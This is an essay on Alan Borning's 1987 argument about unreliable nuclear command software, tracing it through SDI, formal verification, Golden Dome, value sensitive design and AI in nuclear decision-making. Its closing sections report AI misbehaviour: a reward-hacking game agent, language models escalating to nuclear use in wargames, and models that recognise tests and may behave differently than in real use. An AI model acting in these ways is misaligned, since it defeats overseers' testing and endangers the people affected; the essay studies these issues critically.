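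The group agreed that no full-scale test was possible short of war. It pointed out that the same was true of the country's offensive missiles, which people trusted because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to work in a war. If satellites were equally independent, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole system would perform. A Heritage Foundation paper, *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, similarly argued that many small computers with separate software would be less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one central system.

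Borning replied that a satellite acting on its own would have to do everything the whole system did, so its software would be just as complex and hard to test. The satellites would also affect one another whether or not their designers wanted them to. They would need to share data to tell warheads from decoys, and when one satellite destroyed a warhead, the debris and radiation could confuse another's sensors.

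Another weakness of the comparison with missiles is that it only works for failures that affect one missile at a time, such as a bad weld. If 100 satellites run the same program and the program mistakes a new type of decoy for a warhead, all 100 will make the same mistake, which is the Browns Ferry problem again. Different teams could write different programs for different satellites, but the teams might still share false beliefs about Soviet decoys.

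A better reply from SDI's defenders was that the shield did not have to be perfect. The Eastport group did not expect early versions to be "near-perfect", but thought they would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to make a Soviet planner unsure that an attack would succeed. Untested software might add to that uncertainty.

This answers Parnas if the aim is to strengthen deterrence, but Reagan had promised to replace deterrence. A defence that stopped 95 per cent of 5,000 warheads would still let 250 through. Since nobody could know beforehand whether it would stop 95 per cent or 5 per cent, the United States would have to keep its nuclear missiles.

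Even a modest shield could switch on by mistake. Borning thought this less serious in itself than launching a missile by mistake, but feared that it would set off other alerts, because the shield would be connected to the rest of the nuclear forces. The programme's director, General James Abrahamson, suggested putting important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning answered that a crisis was the worst possible time for the shield to switch on by accident.

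### The AI battle manager

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began another programme in 1983, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA planned to spend $600 million over five years on microelectronics and artificial intelligence. One goal was a battle management system that would monitor incoming information, suggest courses of action, send out orders and compare events with its predictions.

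The AI of the time consisted largely of rules that programmers collected from human experts. Borning shared CPSR's worry about unanticipated situations, since experts could supply rules only for the situations they had thought of. Parnas wrote, more harshly, that programmers added a rule whenever they found a case the old rules did not cover, and ended up with a program whose behaviour was hard to predict. He also asked whether there were any experts to copy, since nobody had experience of telling warheads from decoys in flight.

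DARPA's director published a reply to CPSR, and Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at PARC, where CPSR had started, wrote a more favourable assessment of the programme. According to Finn and DuPont, the programme's supporters saw a chance to change computer science research for generations, and DARPA's managers had included the weapons partly to satisfy generals and justify the spending to Congress. Those may be good reasons to fund the research, but they do not show that anyone could rely on the battle manager. People had defended SDI to Parnas in the same way, saying that the software could not be built but that the money might pay for good science.

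### What machine-written proofs have changed

In 1985 Smith put the limit of program verification at a few hundred lines. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, verifying 6 to 10 million lines of SDI software would have taken about 14,000 to 23,000 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the length.

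AI has removed much of this labour. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, as the journalist Tom Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

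Parnas had warned that nobody should trust a long proof that only its author had read. A small program called a proof checker now verifies such proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. McCarthy's optimism about the labour of proof has turned out to be better founded than Parnas's pessimism.

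Claude's proofs use a narrow specification, which requires only that the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or violating a condition that their programmers wrote into the code. The proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system, so Fetzer's gap remains. They also apply to programs that do one thing at a time, whereas a missile defence would have many computers working at once.

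The requirement that a program not crash is fairly easy to define and applies to almost every program. Defining "reports an attack only when there is one" in terms of radar signals is much harder. Even if Claude had proved that the 1960 warning program would never crash, the program would still have reported the moon as a missile attack.

AI may help here too. A current model would surely include the moon in a list of things that might reflect a radar beam, and designers who used it to make such lists would probably leave fewer gaps. But although a proof checker can reject a faulty proof, no existing program can reject an incomplete list of everything that might happen.

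### Golden Dome

The United States is again trying to build a missile shield partly in space. President Trump ordered the programme, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces its planned orbiting computers to Brilliant Pebbles, a Reagan-era plan for swarms of small interceptors. They therefore also descend from the kind of decentralised design that the Eastport group wanted. The article also reports that SpaceX is building nearly every layer. Relying on one company could make the parts easier to fit together, but one mistaken assumption could also affect several layers.

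Parnas's objections are weaker if the shield only has to stop a small attack. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes such a shield, intended to stop an attack meant to kill the country's leaders or one by a rogue state. The military can imitate an attack by a few missiles far more realistically than one by thousands. It would still need about 30 successful tests in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than one time in ten, and the tests would have to include decoys like the ones an enemy would use.

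The Golden Dome programme has taken software seriously from the start. Its first large-scale tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). But outside scrutiny is weaker. In 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office, partly because it planned to oversee Golden Dome's tests, according to people who spoke to Albon (2025) for *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*.

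Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also want AI to speed up decisions in Golden Dome's command and control system. Speed is essential for hitting a missile while its engine is burning. Faster decisions would also leave officers less time for the kind of check that showed, in 1960, that an apparent missile attack was radar echoes from the moon.

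## After 1987: value sensitive design and the same arguments applied to AI

Borning's argument soon reached readers outside computing through *Breakthrough* (1988), a collection of essays by Soviet and Western scholars on preventing nuclear war, edited by Anatoly Gromyko and Martin Hellman. It included a much shorter version of the article, in which Borning cut nearly everything on limited nuclear war and missile defence but kept the argument about specifications. He also added a comparison of the United States and the Soviet Union. He took the death rates of astronauts and cosmonauts, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, as signs that supposedly reliable systems failed about equally often in both countries, though so few accidents are weak evidence for a failure rate.

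In *Breakthrough*, Borning returned to the 1985 wording and called nuclear war caused by an isolated error "probably not a significant risk". Borning's 1987 article had called it "probably not a primary risk". The *Breakthrough* wording is more reassuring, because a risk can be significant without being the main one. But both versions only compare this risk "with other dangers".

Later philosophical work on program verification cites the 1987 article, and Finn and DuPont cite it as part of CPSR's work on nuclear war. A University of Washington computer science course still included it in its materials in winter 2019.

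### CPSR after the Cold War

CPSR moved away from nuclear weapons soon after the article appeared. Its membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89 and fell to 2,100 by 1991, as the Cold War ended and foundation grants dried up. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new online rights group, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties, the largest donation CPSR had ever received.

Some of the new work used the same arguments about computer reliability. CPSR objected to an FBI crime database partly because it was unreliable and might flag innocent people, a civilian version of the false alert. The FBI dropped a plan to use the database to track people's movements. But Terry Winograd complained in 1991 that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work, and that their arguments were legal and social rather than technical. He suggested splitting CPSR in two.

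CPSR also helped bring participatory design to the United States and hosted the first conference on it there. Scandinavian labour activists had developed the practice in the 1970s to give workers a say in designing the systems they would use. In his later work, Borning was similarly concerned with whose wishes a system should serve.

### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman, who also worked at the University of Washington, pioneered value sensitive design in the 1990s. According to its website, *About VSD*, the method is meant to give designers a systematic way to consider human values at every stage of their work. Winograd attended the first workshop on the method in 1999, and Borning and Friedman organised the second in Seattle in 2000.

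Friedman, the psychologist Peter Kahn and Borning set out the method in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006). Designers carry out three kinds of investigation:

- In a conceptual investigation, they ask whom the technology will affect, which values are at stake, and what to do when those values conflict.
- In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, observation and experiments to find out how people respond to the technology.
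- In a technical investigation, they examine how particular features support or hinder a value, and design features that support it better.

The investigations inform one another. An interview may reveal a value that the designers missed, leading them to revisit the concepts and then the software.

The method also requires designers to consider indirect stakeholders, people who never use a system but are affected by it. In one of the chapter's examples, a screen in a windowless office shows live video of a public plaza. The office worker is a direct stakeholder, and the people walking through the plaza are indirect stakeholders. A designer who consulted only the office worker might never hear about privacy concerns. By this definition, the direct stakeholders of a missile warning system are a few officers and leaders, and the indirect stakeholders include almost everyone else.

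### UrbanSim

Borning's own main case was UrbanSim, a computer model of how cities grow. In his short autobiography, *Alan Borning*, he says it simulates development over 20 to 30 years to inform decisions about transport and land use. The model represents the choices of households, businesses and property developers, and works with a separate model of travel. Planners can run it with and without a proposed road and compare the results.

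UrbanSim predicts where households will move by giving each location a score, V, for things such as price and access to jobs. With only two locations, a suburb and the city centre, the chance that a household chooses the suburb is:

P(suburb) = e^V(suburb) / (e^V(suburb) + e^V(centre))

Suppose, for illustration, that both locations score 1, so each attracts half of 10,000 households. If a new highway raises the suburb's score to 1.5, its share rises to about 62 per cent, or 6,225 households. An environmental group might report this output as farmland lost to 1,225 more homes, while estate agents might report the same output as 1,225 more families living where they want to.

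The UrbanSim team therefore separated the values that the model should support from those of the people arguing over its results. The first group included fairness, accountability and democratic decision-making. The second included protecting the environment, leaving room for businesses to expand and limiting government interference. The team did not try to settle disagreements about the second group. It worked on "indicators", measures such as the amount of farmland remaining, so that people with different priorities could find the results they cared about and check how the model had produced them.

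In 1987, Borning had given an example of how a public model can go wrong. Floods along the lower Colorado River in 1983 killed six people, and Nevada's governor blamed a "monumental mistake" in federal computer projections of melting snow, which had led officials to keep too much water behind the dams. Borning did not present UrbanSim as an answer to that mistake, and his autobiography describes the nuclear work and value sensitive design without connecting them.

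Still, it is reasonable to connect value sensitive design to Borning's 1987 concern that a specification might not match "the perhaps unarticulated desires of the user". The method can help designers bring out more of those desires, as well as the desires of people who are not users. It helps less with events that nobody has thought of. For example, interviews with people living under the flight path of a Soviet missile would probably not have revealed that the moon could set off a false warning.

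In 2012 Borning and Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM, criticised the method in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*. They wrote that it sometimes "overclaims" and that this discouraged others from using it. They proposed four changes. Designers would not have to accept that certain values are universal. Authors who publish lists of values would say what culture and viewpoint the lists come from. Reports would include more of what participants said, and researchers would be open about their own position.

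These criticisms raise a difficulty that Borning did not examine in 1987, when he treated the main problem as finding out what "we" intend. Designers can follow the method carefully and still write down mostly their own values. That would matter a great deal for a nuclear system, because the people of two hostile countries have a stake in it but only one country writes the specification.

Friedman and David Hendry published an updated edition of their book on the method in 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026). On the podcast, Friedman said engineers often object that they are not moral philosophers. CPSR's founders had faced the same objection and relied on technical arguments in response.

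### Borning on artificial intelligence

Borning had worked on AI himself. The bibliography *Alan Borning* lists a 1983 paper on building expert systems with encyclopaedic knowledge, which he wrote with Douglas Lenat and others. Lenat later spent decades trying to give computers common sense.

In 1987 Borning wrote that computers, "including current artificial intelligence systems", were "notoriously lacking in common sense" and would not usually indicate when they had gone beyond the limits of their abilities. He made this point about "data fusion", the automatic merging of reports from many sensors into one picture. As data increased and response times shortened, people would have less opportunity to check the computer's output. He also predicted that fast computers and AI might lead to battles, including nuclear ones, "largely controlled by computer".

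Those remain his clearest public statements on the subject. The bibliography runs to 2024, and none of its later titles concerns military AI.

Others from the same circle wrote more directly about AI in weapons. Jacky, whom Borning thanked for help with the 1987 article, collected his writings from 1985 to 1987 in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, including a history of the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme. More recently, the philosopher Steven Umbrello has applied value sensitive design to AI and written about autonomous weapons. The podcast Radical AI lists the 2006 chapter among the resources for its interview with Umbrello, so his link to Borning is through Borning's later work. Most of the people in the debates below reach similar conclusions from accidents, experiments or the mathematics of AI, without relying on Borning.

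### AI in nuclear command

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has made one of the strongest cases against using AI in nuclear command. In *Breakthrough*, Borning cited her 1986 survey of software safety. Leveson (2019) argued in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that very conservative engineering was the main reason past false alarms had not led to disaster. To prevent accidental detonations, for example, engineers relied on simple mechanical devices and avoided software. She concluded that nuclear command should exclude "unassurable technologies like AI" and use as little software as possible.

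Her argument rests on accidents in which every part worked. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals, as engineers knew it would. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would affect each other. This is close to Borning's account of the moon over Greenland, except that the overlooked event came from inside the system.

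Leveson and Borning drew opposite lessons from the space shuttle. Borning saw the delayed first launch as evidence that software could fail despite great care. Leveson saw the shuttle's very low rate of software errors in flight as proof that software need not be unreliable. Both can be right, because engineers found the timing fault on the ground and could then learn about the software from many real flights. A nuclear command system has no equivalent of those flights.

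She also rejected methods that start building software before the requirements are written. Borning's UrbanSim team used one of these "agile" methods, as the title of a 2003 paper shows. The approach suits a city model because planners can object to a result and programmers can change the software before anyone builds a road. Commanders who discover a missing requirement during an attack cannot wait for programmers to fix the software.

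Supporters of AI in early warning point out that the existing system is not safe either. Software that compared satellite data, radar tracks and missile test schedules within seconds might find an innocent explanation for an alarm before officers had finished telephoning one another. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

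Suppose there are 1,000 false warnings for every real one, and an AI checker confirms 99 per cent of real warnings but only 1 per cent of false ones. It would confirm about 10 false warnings for each real one, so a confirmed warning would be real about one time in 11, compared with one time in 1,001 without the checker. This is a large improvement, but a president who launched whenever the checker confirmed a warning would still usually be wrong.

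The 1 per cent figure would be hard to establish. By the rule used for other software tests, engineers would need about 300 false warnings in a row without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. At one serious false alert a year, that would take about three centuries. They could simulate the warnings, but the simulations would include only the kinds of false warning they had thought of.

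It would be safer to use AI only to give officers reasons to doubt a warning, and never to count its agreement as confirmation. If the AI then made a mistake, the likely result would be a delayed retaliation. As long as missile submarines can survive a first strike, that delay would do a country much less harm than a mistaken launch. This would work only if officers followed the rule, and an officer who had seen the AI correctly flag a hundred warnings as false might well be frightened when it didn't flag the next one.

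Governments have concentrated on who makes the final decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

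Human control over the decision would not have prevented any of the false alerts that Borning described. People were in control in June 1980, and the danger was that a computer had given them false information. Borning's remarks on data fusion apply to this problem, because a president with a few minutes and a single picture assembled by AI makes the decision but has little means of checking the picture.

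Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to give in to its opponent. All-out nuclear attacks were rare.

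The models played each other, with no human players for comparison, so the 95 per cent figure does not show that they were more aggressive than people would have been. A more useful finding is that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more willing to escalate when it faced a fixed deadline. Testing it only without deadlines would have given the wrong idea of how it behaves under pressure, which is the kind of error Borning feared from testing a warning system only in peacetime.

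### Saying what an AI should do

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often meet a version of Borning's specification problem. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, though the designers wanted it to finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing. It had met its specification, as did Brian Cantwell Smith's imaginary program that factored 14 into 1 and 14.

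Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a design with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification. They stated that the proof holds relative to the world model, the same point Borning made with the phrase "relative consistency".

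Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that nobody has a good enough model of the world for the threats that matter most. To prove that an AI's biological design could harm no one, for instance, researchers would need a far more complete model of the human body than exists. AI can now write proofs easily, but this does little to answer the objection. Supporters can reply that the world model would at least be written down, so critics could look for omissions, and that the method may work well for narrow tasks. That seems right for tasks like controlling a factory machine. The objection is much stronger for a nuclear crisis, because a model of two governments would have to include how frightened people interpret one another's actions.

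Borning's argument does not fully apply to language models, because he assumed that people would write a specification and that programmers would then follow it. Developers of language models write instructions and principles, but training shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers resemble good examples or earn high ratings. No document states what the model should do in every situation, so a verifier has no complete specification to check it against.

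Borning did notice a small case of this. In 1979 five nuclear reactors had to shut down because of an error in the program that predicted how they would withstand earthquakes. The program should have added the absolute values of certain numbers, but it let positive and negative numbers cancel, so 5 and −4 would have produced 1 instead of 9. Borning wrote in a footnote that he could not tell whether the fault lay in the specification or the program. There had probably been no separate specification, so "the program itself became the model".

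The lack of written rules also has an advantage. Unlike the expert systems Borning criticised, a language model can often handle situations none of its developers imagined, and it can flag a report as suspicious. His complaint that computers lack common sense is therefore weaker today. His complaint that systems do not indicate when a situation is beyond their competence remains stronger, because a model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

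### Testing a system that may recognise the test

Developers can test an AI model far more often than the Air Force could test NORAD. Running 30,000 simulated crises is now practical, but the simulations would still leave out whatever their designers had not anticipated.

Learned systems add a problem that Borning did not foresee. Recent models can often detect that they are being tested. In November 1979, NORAD's displays showed simulated missiles as real because the computers could not distinguish a test from an attack. A model that can distinguish them may behave more cautiously in a test than in a real crisis, so even many good test results would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a crisis. It could also make the opposite mistake to NORAD's computers and treat a real attack as an exercise.
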